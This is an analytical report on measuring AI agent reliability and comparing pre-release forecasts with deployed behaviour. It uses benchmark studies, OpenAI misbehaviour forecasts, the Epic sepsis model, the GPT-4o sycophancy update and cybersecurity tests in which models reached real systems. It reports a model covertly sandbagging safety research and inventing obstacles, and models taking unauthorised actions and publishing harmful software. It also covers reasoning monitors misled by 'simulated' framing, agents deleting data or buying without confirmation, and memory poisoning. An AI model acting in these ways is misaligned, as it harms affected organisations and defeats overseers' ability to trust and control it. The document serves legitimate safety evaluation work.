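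Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown use by giving successive models the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues did this in their study of agent reliability, whose final version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, leaving out the 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

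Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. It then faced reworded instructions, altered data formats, and tools that failed with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. Rabanser and colleagues grouped the results into four dimensions:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same
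- robustness, or how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when wording, formats or tools change
- predictability, or how well the agent's confidence matches its success
- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that could do.

The overall reliability score runs from 0 to 1 and averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is reported separately, because an average could hide a rare but severe failure.

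In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which hosts the study's online results, average accuracy across the 15 models ranged from 17% to 80%, while the reliability score ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The next table compares the weakest model with two recent OpenAI models.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 13% | 33% | 63% |
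| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Predictability | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| **τ-bench** | | | |
| Accuracy | 21% | 60% | 80% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The GAIA scores come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page and its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5. The τ-bench scores for the two older models come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

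Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and much less on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier. They found no gain on GAIA from GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 over their predecessors. But the table shows a gain for GPT-5.5, from 0.72 to 0.79, so they were probably comparing it with GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting, which they also tested. Most of the gain in the table comes from robustness, where the GPT-5.2 entry was unusually weak.

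Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

Safety improved the most. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A language model judged the violations, and 26 tasks is a small sample, but judging errors or chance are unlikely to explain a drop this large. The overall reliability score excludes safety, so it doesn't reflect this improvement.

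### Does the score measure reliability?

By the engineering definition of reliability, the rise in accuracy is itself a gain in reliability on these tasks. The average failure rate was 83% for the least accurate model and 20% for the most accurate. In *New Paper*, an article about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they instead use "accuracy" for how often an agent fails and "reliability" for what kinds of failures it has. Their finding is therefore that the kinds of failures agents have improved more slowly than the number of failures.

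The study's reliability score was designed not to rise automatically with accuracy, but the two are still connected. The connection is clearest in consistency of outcomes, which the study calculates as (2p − 1)² for a success rate p, so an agent that always fails a task gets the maximum score of 1. Claude 3 Haiku consistently failed most of the questions on GAIA and therefore scored 0.84 for consistency of outcomes, the same as the most accurate model and higher than GPT-5.5, which scored 0.60.

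Models may well become less consistent for a while as they improve. Suppose an old model never solves a task, its successor solves it half the time, and the model after that always solves it. The consistency score for the task goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, though each model is more useful than the last. Some of the flat trend in consistency may come from tasks that models have begun to solve but don't yet solve every time.

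Predictability has the opposite problem, because higher accuracy can raise it even if the agent gets no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. The study measures predictability with the Brier score, which here is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would score 0.35 at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on τ-bench and 0.83 at GPT-5.5's. The models' own scores were 0.38 and 0.84.

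A better test of self-knowledge is whether the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. The study reports the probability that it does so for a randomly chosen success and failure, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On GAIA, this probability was 0.73 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.76 for GPT-5.5, but only 0.57 for the most accurate model. A user could therefore learn very little from that model's confidence about which answers to check. This result supports the study's main conclusion better than the overall score does.

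Measurement errors also affected the results. An early version of the consistency formula scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed, although an agent that succeeded four times out of five should have scored 0.36. Outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75% in the early results, and from 55% to 87% after the researchers corrected the formula, tested newer models and repaired the GAIA setup. The repairs included closing three routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers or identify the benchmark. One route existed because the file containing each question also contained the correct answer.

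Whether the gains are "small" depends partly on the scale. The gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 shrank by more than half, from 0.31 for the lowest-scoring model to 0.13 for the highest. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect their early trend to continue in a straight line, which would take agents to perfect reliability in about three years. Their reason is that they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Reliability-growth models usually have the same property. They also think accuracy would need to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering for high-stakes unsupervised work.

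### Repeated runs of other models

Studies that count only successes give a more favourable picture of newer models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how often models solved tasks within their reach on repeated attempts. Newer models repeated their successes more often on every benchmark in the study except HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions. This measure gives no credit for consistent failure, which may explain much of the disagreement with Rabanser and colleagues.

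*The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) also found some improvement in agents that call outside software. In earlier work, the rate at which some models succeeded on every attempt fell by almost half by the fourth repeat. The newer models showed a smaller but still noticeable drop. On CORE-Bench, where agents now pass about 93% of the time, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found in a small sample that more accurate agents tended to be more consistent, as one would expect if inconsistency peaks partway through learning a task. The same agents reported an average confidence of only 32%, so a user who relied on that figure to decide what to check would have checked a lot of correct work.

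Even recent agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests programming inside a game engine, the success rate fell by about 31 percentage points when agents had to succeed on all five attempts instead of at least one. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at analytical tasks. On one group of 48 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded at least once on 48% and all three times on 29%. It failed every attempt on another group of 18 tasks, so it was consistent there but not useful. On a third group, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either every time or never.

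Small differences between models in such tests may mean little. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured how often a Claude Sonnet model's score changed when it repeated a task. The score changed on 25% of 87 tasks in one round of testing and on 46% of 50 tasks in another, with the same settings. The 50 tasks came from the original 87. If they were chosen at random, about 13 should have varied, but 23 did. An analyst who tested one model in the first round and an equally reliable successor in the second could have reported a large loss of reliability.

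### Is a new model a repaired system or a new one?

A language model doesn't normally learn from use between updates. Its failure rate can still change when the company alters its instructions, filters or tools, or when users change what they ask, but most reliability growth has to come in steps, when a new version replaces the old one. Whether those steps belong on one curve depends on whether the new version is the old system repaired or a different system.

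Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a kind of repair, which would let an analyst combine the records of different versions. They also require retesting after every change, but combining the records is compatible with that if the analyst uses the old record only to study the trend.

Joining the records is risky because a successor can fix old defects while adding new ones. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 tasks. Its successor halves the rate of every known failure, to a total of one in 2,000, but has a new defect that causes one failure in 1,500 tasks. The overall failure rate then rises to about one in 860, but an analyst who tracks only the known failures would record a 50% improvement.

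Something like this happened with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI described it as less prone to losing data than its predecessor, but in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), the company reported that it sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

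Nobody could have predicted this failure from GPT-5.6 Sol's record or detected it with a test of GPT-6 Astra's overall coding ability. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and said that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. The model failed by hiding its poor effort, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Growth models assume that repairs add few new defects, but here a defect got worse during the training that was supposed to improve the model.

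An analyst who treats each successor as a new system avoids crediting it with reliability that only earlier models have shown. The analyst then estimates the failure rate afresh for each release and uses earlier models only as a reference class, as with earlier rockets before a maiden flight. The analyst can still check whether each generation starts with a lower failure rate than the last, but gets only one data point per generation. If the order were random, three generations would show a steady decline one time in six.

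A developer can use different approaches for different failures. For lost files, a developer can run the same test on both models and reasonably put the two rates on one curve. The hidden underperformance needs a record that starts with GPT-6 Astra. The combined failure rate should include both kinds of failure, plus an allowance for undiscovered new defects. Each configuration of the Centaur rocket stage had its own growth curve, which suggests that the allowance should be larger after a major redesign than after a small update.

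### No curve, or no data?

Waymo comes close to a real case of no reliability growth, because outsiders know the miles driven and the injury-crash rate has stayed about the same. Outsiders usually don't have the numbers to tell whether chatbots and agents are becoming more reliable. They couldn't detect a halving of the failure rate from a news database with a dozen relevant entries a year, even if use stayed constant.

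The developers have far more data than they need. Suppose one version of a chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations and the next fails once in 20,000. An analyst would need about 460,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A chatbot that handles a billion conversations a day produces that many in less than a minute.

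Recognising the failures is harder than collecting the conversations. Someone has to decide which answers were wrong or harmful, and an automatic checker will miss some of these and flag some good answers by mistake. If the company improves its checker when it releases a new model, the measured failure rate may rise even though the model is better. To put both versions' failure rates on one curve, the company would have to run the same checker on saved conversations from each.

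## How have pre-release assessments of AI systems compared with what followed?

Developers rarely publish a predicted failure rate and then measure the same rate in use. In the best-documented case, OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave in 20 known ways, and most of its forecasts were right to within a factor of two. Other assessments were badly wrong, usually because the tests measured the wrong thing or left out conditions that later arose in use.

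### A sepsis alarm that did worse in an outside test

By 2021, hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, had put the model's accuracy at 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Accuracy here means the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would get 50%.

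Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When a patient with sepsis was compared with one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time. Its error rate was therefore 37%, which is 1.5 to 2.2 times the 17% to 24% implied by Epic's figures. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model's advantage over guessing was at most half of what Epic had claimed.

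The practical results were worse than that ratio suggests. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. It also raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients, according to MedCity News (2021). Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays, so only about one alert in eight could have been for a patient who had it.

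Epic disputed the study, and much of the disagreement was about what counts as a correct prediction. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The Michigan team also left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in, because an alarm that goes off after a doctor has started treatment can count as a success even though it gives the doctor no new information. The study doesn't show how much of the gap came from these choices and how much from differences between Michigan's patients and those in Epic's own data.

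Epic revised the model in 2022. The company changed the model's definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it.

### A chatbot update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. According to the company's statement, which lennxa reproduces in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

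OpenAI said that its offline tests before release generally gave good results, and that users in a limited trial comparing the new version with the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed their impressions. OpenAI staff had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's release tests measured it.

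A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped. People often like being flattered, so the fault counted as a success in the trial, and more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The same problem affected training. In an explanation quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, and later said this may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

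Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and trial results over its testers' concerns, but he had the benefit of hindsight. The testers were more worried about tone and style than about flattery, and some tester probably feels uneasy about many updates that turn out fine. To know how much weight their unease deserved, OpenAI would have needed a record of how often such warnings had preceded real problems. It also never published a predicted or measured rate of flattering answers, so nobody can calculate how far off the assessment was.

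### Test environments that weren't sealed off

In 2026, several companies found that their models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to break into an imaginary organisation's computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. It believed this itself, but a partner company had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

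The false belief about the surroundings weakened several protections at once, just as a single cause could disable all of the imaginary spaceplane's power units. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. This is standard in such tests and would have mattered less in a sealed environment. Anthropic later checked whether a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have caught the worst incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning described the targets as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

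The open connection only partly explains the incidents, because a model could have stopped when it saw signs that the systems were real. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models kept stating that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of the other models stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

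A test by the UK AI Security Institute separates the two causes more clearly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model still took unauthorised actions. So repairing the test environment would not have been enough to prevent these actions.

Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of behaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted way to succeed. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise of this kind, and Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably too high for ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models, and every model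 that did harm said it thought some part of the situation was fake. Even so, testers could have found a failure this common without millions of tests if they had thought of the conditions that produced it.

A failure rate calculated from the number of tests can be misleading. In July, Anthropic reported finding three incidents in a review of 141,006 runs. Those incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. But the total counts runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and most of them may have had no open connection or may have offered an ordinary solution. The search also missed some runs with internet access, including the run with the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

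OpenAI had a similar incident that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). Pan and colleagues note that some agents in such tests got past barriers, while others used a connection that was already available. They treat the incidents as failures of containment and oversight as well as of the models.

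OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic says its classifiers would have prevented the three incidents it studied in depth. If they are right, we can learn little from these incidents about the danger to ordinary customers. But both companies ran these checks after they knew what the safeguards had to catch, and a new incident would be a harder test.

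### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

Williams and colleagues provide the best numerical comparison. In a simulation, they had a new model reply to its predecessor's conversations, counted the bad answers with an automatic grader, and used the result as a forecast. After the model's release, they applied the same grader to its real conversations. The table shows rates per 100,000 answers for 8 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they forecast for GPT-5.4. Each ratio is the measured rate divided by the forecast.

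| Misbehaviour | Previous model, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
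| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

Across all 20 kinds, the median ratio was about 1.2, and 15 forecasts were within a factor of two. The measured rate was higher than the forecast in 12 cases, lower in 7 and the same in 1, which could easily be due to chance. The large errors are more worrying, because all five forecasts that were off by more than a factor of two were too low. The largest overestimate was only about 1.5 times the measured rate. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, all five large errors would be in the same direction about 6% of the time.

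A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, did nearly as well. It was within a factor of two for 13 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and its worst error was about a factor of five. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but no better on the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance. Its advantage was in predicting changes. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and it predicted the tripling in misreporting of tools almost exactly.

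Over three releases, tests made of difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7 of 13 large changes, compared with 12 for the simulation. For example, they missed a rise in extremist content, finding none from either GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, though the rate in real use rose from about 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 answers. Both methods predicted that sexual content would fall with GPT-5.2, but it rose by about two-thirds.

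OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, including those made in hindsight for earlier models. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues calculate that the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the service.

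They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's answers. The prediction held in the roughly 700,000 conversations they examined, provided that their search would have caught any new kind that occurred at least ten times.

These results come with some limits:

- The researchers registered forecasts before the release but revised them afterwards, when they improved the simulation. They had not yet looked at the results, so they couldn't fit the forecasts to them, but the figures in the table aren't strictly pre-release forecasts.
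- The same grader judged both sets of answers. If it misses half of all made-up facts, the forecast and the measured rate will both be too low and can still agree.
- The study covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations without attached files. It doesn't check forecasts for coding agents, and it can't measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Misbehaviour rates also changed while a model was in use, often by more than they differed from one model to the next, so even a perfect forecast for one fortnight could be wrong for the following month.

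Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. OpenAI suggests that independent researchers could use this method to examine new models. They would still need the company to tell them how often the failures occurred.

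### Claims that were partly right or impossible to check

A company can publish a forecast and later be unable to check it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 56 in 100,000 answers would break the company's harassment policy, and warned that such estimates could be significantly biased. By the next release, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the forecast with the measured rate. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for the new model, about a sixth of the earlier forecast. It also predicts no significant change in harassment, so most of the difference between the forecasts probably comes from the method.

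OpenAI also reported in the GPT-5.6 document that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, though it still did so rarely. The model scored slightly lower than its predecessor at avoiding overwriting data, and OpenAI had stopped relying on the extra cautionary instructions it had given earlier models. Complaints about deleted files followed the same month. OpenAI had identified the right kind of problem, but it published no deletion rate for real use, so nobody outside the company can tell whether "rarely" was accurate.

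Comparisons between models can be right on average and still miss a new failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. In November, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had made a poor effort on safety research and hidden this, which GPT-5.6 Sol had barely done. GPT-6 Astra may still be better behaved overall.

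### Is there a typical error?

There are too few cases to give a typical ratio of observed to predicted failure for AI systems. For the sepsis model, the ratio was 1.5 to 2.2 on one measure at one hospital system. For the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the median ratio was 1.2, but all 20 forecasts come from one model and one simulation, so they are closer to one case than to 20. The GPT-4o update and the cybersecurity tests have no ratio because nobody had predicted a rate.

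That missing prediction also makes the available ratios look better than they should, because a ratio can be calculated only for a failure that forecasters had already identified. The ratios of roughly two to ten for spacecraft and reactors include accidents that analysts had overlooked, so they aren't comparable with the median of 1.2 for known misbehaviour.

Publicity also distorts the choice of cases. Rabanser and colleagues list three agents that failed in use after their developers had judged them capable: the Replit agent that deleted a database, an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that advised businesses to break the law. All three reached the news because they failed, so such a list can't show how often assessments are wrong.

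Developers' own publications may have the opposite bias, since a company can choose which forecasts to check and which results to release. Williams and colleagues limited this bias by registering their forecasts and reporting the 21-fold error, but this is one study by a company assessing its own models. The outside check on the sepsis model was possible because the hospital had its own patient records, and few customers of a chatbot company have comparable records.

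## How should a pre-release claim for a new AI system be built?

AI has no typical ratio of observed to predicted failures, so the developer of a new system has to start from a reference class and justify each departure from it. Rockets have the best-documented record, but people who write about AI disagree about how far that record applies to AI.

### Are rockets a fair comparison?

New rockets can serve as a comparison for new AI systems because neither has a record of use before its first launch. Nearly half of new rockets fail on that launch, so careful preparation is weak evidence of success.

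Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw a more drastic lesson from spaceflight in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare superintelligence (AI smarter than all of humanity together) to a space probe, whose faults often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that their argument concerns superintelligence, not any existing system. In an online supplement, which a commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safe tests can't settle how such an AI would behave, because an AI too weak to kill everyone doesn't have a superintelligence's option of taking over. They compare such tests to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to find out whether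 he would abuse real power over a country. His good behaviour would prove little, because the townspeople could still throw him out.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) adds two examples from Mars missions. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked into its pipes during 11 months of weightlessness and then exploded. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. The engineers of the Viking 1 lander had planned for repairs by radio. In 1982 they sent an update meant to protect its battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. The ability to send repairs doesn't guarantee a second try, because an error can disable the repair system.

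The case against comparing AI to rockets is that an AI developer can run the complete system millions of times before release, offer it to a few users at first, and withdraw it if it misbehaves. A commenter on *Irretrievability* quotes two AI safety researchers who think people will learn a lot from such experience. Paul Christiano expects plenty of useful feedback from trial and error, and Sam Marks thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. In the discussion of *A non-review*, another alignment researcher expects many generations of AI, each with longer and more responsible jobs, before any could take over. Those systems would give no warning only if they hid their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Kraus also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why there should be a sharp divide between AI that people can study safely and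 AI that could do irreversible harm.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied that people can learn from weaker systems, and that what matters is whether they learn enough. One of his critics agrees that failures are already visible and growing, but says developers only patch them one at a time. So the two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems applies to stronger ones, which analogies with Mars probes can't measure.

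The choice of reference class matters most for failures that a developer can't test thousands of times. A rough calculation for current systems can use the formula that reproduces Cross and Vesely's launch estimates, in which the starting estimate counts as much as 1.1 real trials. If a developer starts from the 45% failure rate of new rockets, 3,000 test tasks without a failure reduce the estimate to about 1 in 6,000. Starting from 13% gives about 1 in 20,000. The choice changes the answer by a factor of three, but both figures are well below 1 in 1,000. Without the tests, the developer would have only the starting estimate of 45% or 13%.

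### What makes AI harder than a rocket?

Every copy of an AI model has the same defects. A fault in a rocket usually destroys one vehicle, and the builder can ground the rest. Suppose an agent serves 100,000 phone customers a day and misunderstands a new tariff that 5% of them ask about. If staff take a day to notice, the agent will have given 5,000 customers the wrong price. But one repair fixes every copy, and the developer can pool the records of all copies because they are the same system.

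AI systems also have more open-ended uses. A rocket has one job and a planned trajectory, whereas customers can ask an agent for anything. Memory adds another difficulty, because what an agent stores during one task can affect later ones. Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted false memories in agents just by sending them ordinary-looking queries. The developer can limit both problems by restricting the agent to certain tasks and controlling what it may remember, but this makes the agent less useful.

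An agent can change records, send messages and start other programs, which may alter the conditions of its next task. A more capable system might also choose when to misbehave. Yudkowsky points out that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because they can judge when stealing is worthwhile. The usual reply is that people can control an agent from outside. Pan and colleagues want every tool call and outgoing message to pass through an independent checkpoint that the agent can't alter or switch off.

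### A claim for an agent that handles customer accounts

Suppose a developer has built an agent that changes addresses, switches tariffs and gives credits of up to $50 for a phone company.

The developer first defines failure as any change to an account that the customer didn't ask for or the company's rules don't allow, whether or not anyone complains. Handing a request to a person counts as a success, but the developer also reports how often this happens. The unit of exposure is one request, from the customer's first message until the agent closes the case. The claim covers logged-in customers who write in English about their own accounts, and one fixed version of the model, its instructions and its tools. It covers only changes that staff can undo. The agent has no permission to close accounts, send money out or read other customers' data, and the developer makes a separate claim about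 the system that enforces these limits.

The next step is to choose a reference class. The developer has released three earlier agents for similar work, which made wrong changes in about 1 in 400, 1 in 900 and 1 in 2,500 requests in their first month. Only one would have met a limit of 1 in 1,000. The two worst used older models, but the developer would need evidence that this explains their higher error rates before leaving them out.

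This record gives the developer about one-in-three confidence that the new agent is as good as the best earlier one. With that as the prior, conservative Bayesian inference gives only 75% confidence, after 3,000 clean tests, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Reaching 95% would take about 6,100 clean tests. Zhao and colleagues give a more favourable example involving self-driving vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. If the engineers are already 90% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 miles, they need fewer than 1,000 clean miles to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. Most of the difference between the two examples comes from the prior. The account agent's developer avoids having to justify a prior by reporting the ordinary 95% upper bound.

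The agent also contains older components. The identity check has worked for two years on the same login page, so its record still counts. The permission system is just as old, but until now only human staff have used it, a few times an hour. The agent will send it thousands of requests, including kinds no employee would send. The developer therefore cannot claim credit for the permission system's record until testing it under the new conditions, a precaution Ariane 5's builders missed. The language model is new, so the developer cannot claim credit for it either.

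Cross and Vesely offer a formula for combining a component's early and mature failure rates:

p = (1 − f)p₀ + f·pₑ

Here p₀ is the failure probability of a mature component, pₑ is that of a new one, and f is the share of the early risk that remains. A new design has an f of 1, while Cross and Vesely use 0.12 for upper-stage engines with a good record on other rockets. Suppose a mature identity check fails once in 100,000 requests and a new one fails once in 1,000. With an f of 0.12, the estimate is about 1 in 7,800, almost 13 times the mature rate. So even a small remaining share of the early risk can make up most of the total. The developer shouldn't use this figure to lower the result of the whole-agent tests, because those tests already include the identity check.

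The developer then stops changing the agent and draws 3,000 requests at random from those the phone company received last month. The agent handles them in a copy of the account database, and a checking program compares each account with what it should contain. If the checker finds no wrong changes, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong changes is 1 in 1,000 requests. To test the checker, the developer plants 100 wrong changes. If the checker finds only 80 of them, the 3,000 tests count as only about 2,400, and the bound rises to 1 in 800.

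Random requests will contain few of the most dangerous situations. Pan and colleagues therefore also recommend accelerated testing, in which engineers feed the agent hostile or corrupted inputs, or deliberately break its tools. These tests are good at finding defects, but the developer can't add them to the 3,000, because their mix of tasks doesn't match ordinary use.

Assuming the checker finds all the planted errors, the developer can now make this claim: "On requests like those tested, version 1.0 makes wrong but reversible changes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, with 95% confidence." A list of what the tests don't cover should accompany it:

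- requests of a kind that nobody made last month, such as questions about a new tariff
- customers who try to trick the agent
- problems that arise only when many copies change the same database at once
- errors that build up in the agent's memory over weeks
- different behaviour if the agent recognises that it is working in a copy
- any later version.

### Why not multiply the bound by a safety margin?

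Spacecraft and reactors have often turned out several times riskier than analysts calculated. Benjamin and colleagues propose a margin to correct such calculations, which cover only the scenarios on the analysts' list. Tests of the whole agent don't depend on such a list, and an unknown defect can make a test fail as easily as a known one. A cautious developer who multiplied the test bound by five, and so claimed only 1 in 200, would therefore count many of the unknown risks twice.

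A factor of five may be far too small, however, for conditions that weren't tested. Suppose 2% of real requests are of kinds the tests left out, and the developer knows nothing about how the agent handles them. In the worst case, the agent fails on all of them, and the bound for all requests rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 48. If a filter sends 95% of the unfamiliar requests to human staff, the agent handles only the remaining 5%, which is 0.1% of all requests, and the bound is about 1 in 500. The developer would have to test the filter too.

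The margin does suit the calculated parts of the claim. Suppose the developer calculates that the permission system lets through a forbidden payment once in a million requests. Multiplying that rate by the factors of two to ten from spacecraft and reactors gives between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 100,000. Those factors are only a rough guide because they come from other technologies.

### Releasing the agent in stages

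The developer can strengthen the claim after release by monitoring the agent's work. Making the claim ten times stronger takes ten times as many requests completed without a failure. In the plan below, each stage lasts 15 days, and the agent handles ten times as many requests a day as in the stage before. The last column shows how many failures a day there could be if the true failure rate equaled the limit supported by the previous stage.

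| Stage | Requests a day | Clean requests in this stage | Claim at the end | Possible failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | none | 3,000 | below 1 in 1,000 | none |
| Pilot | 2,000 | 30,000 | below 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
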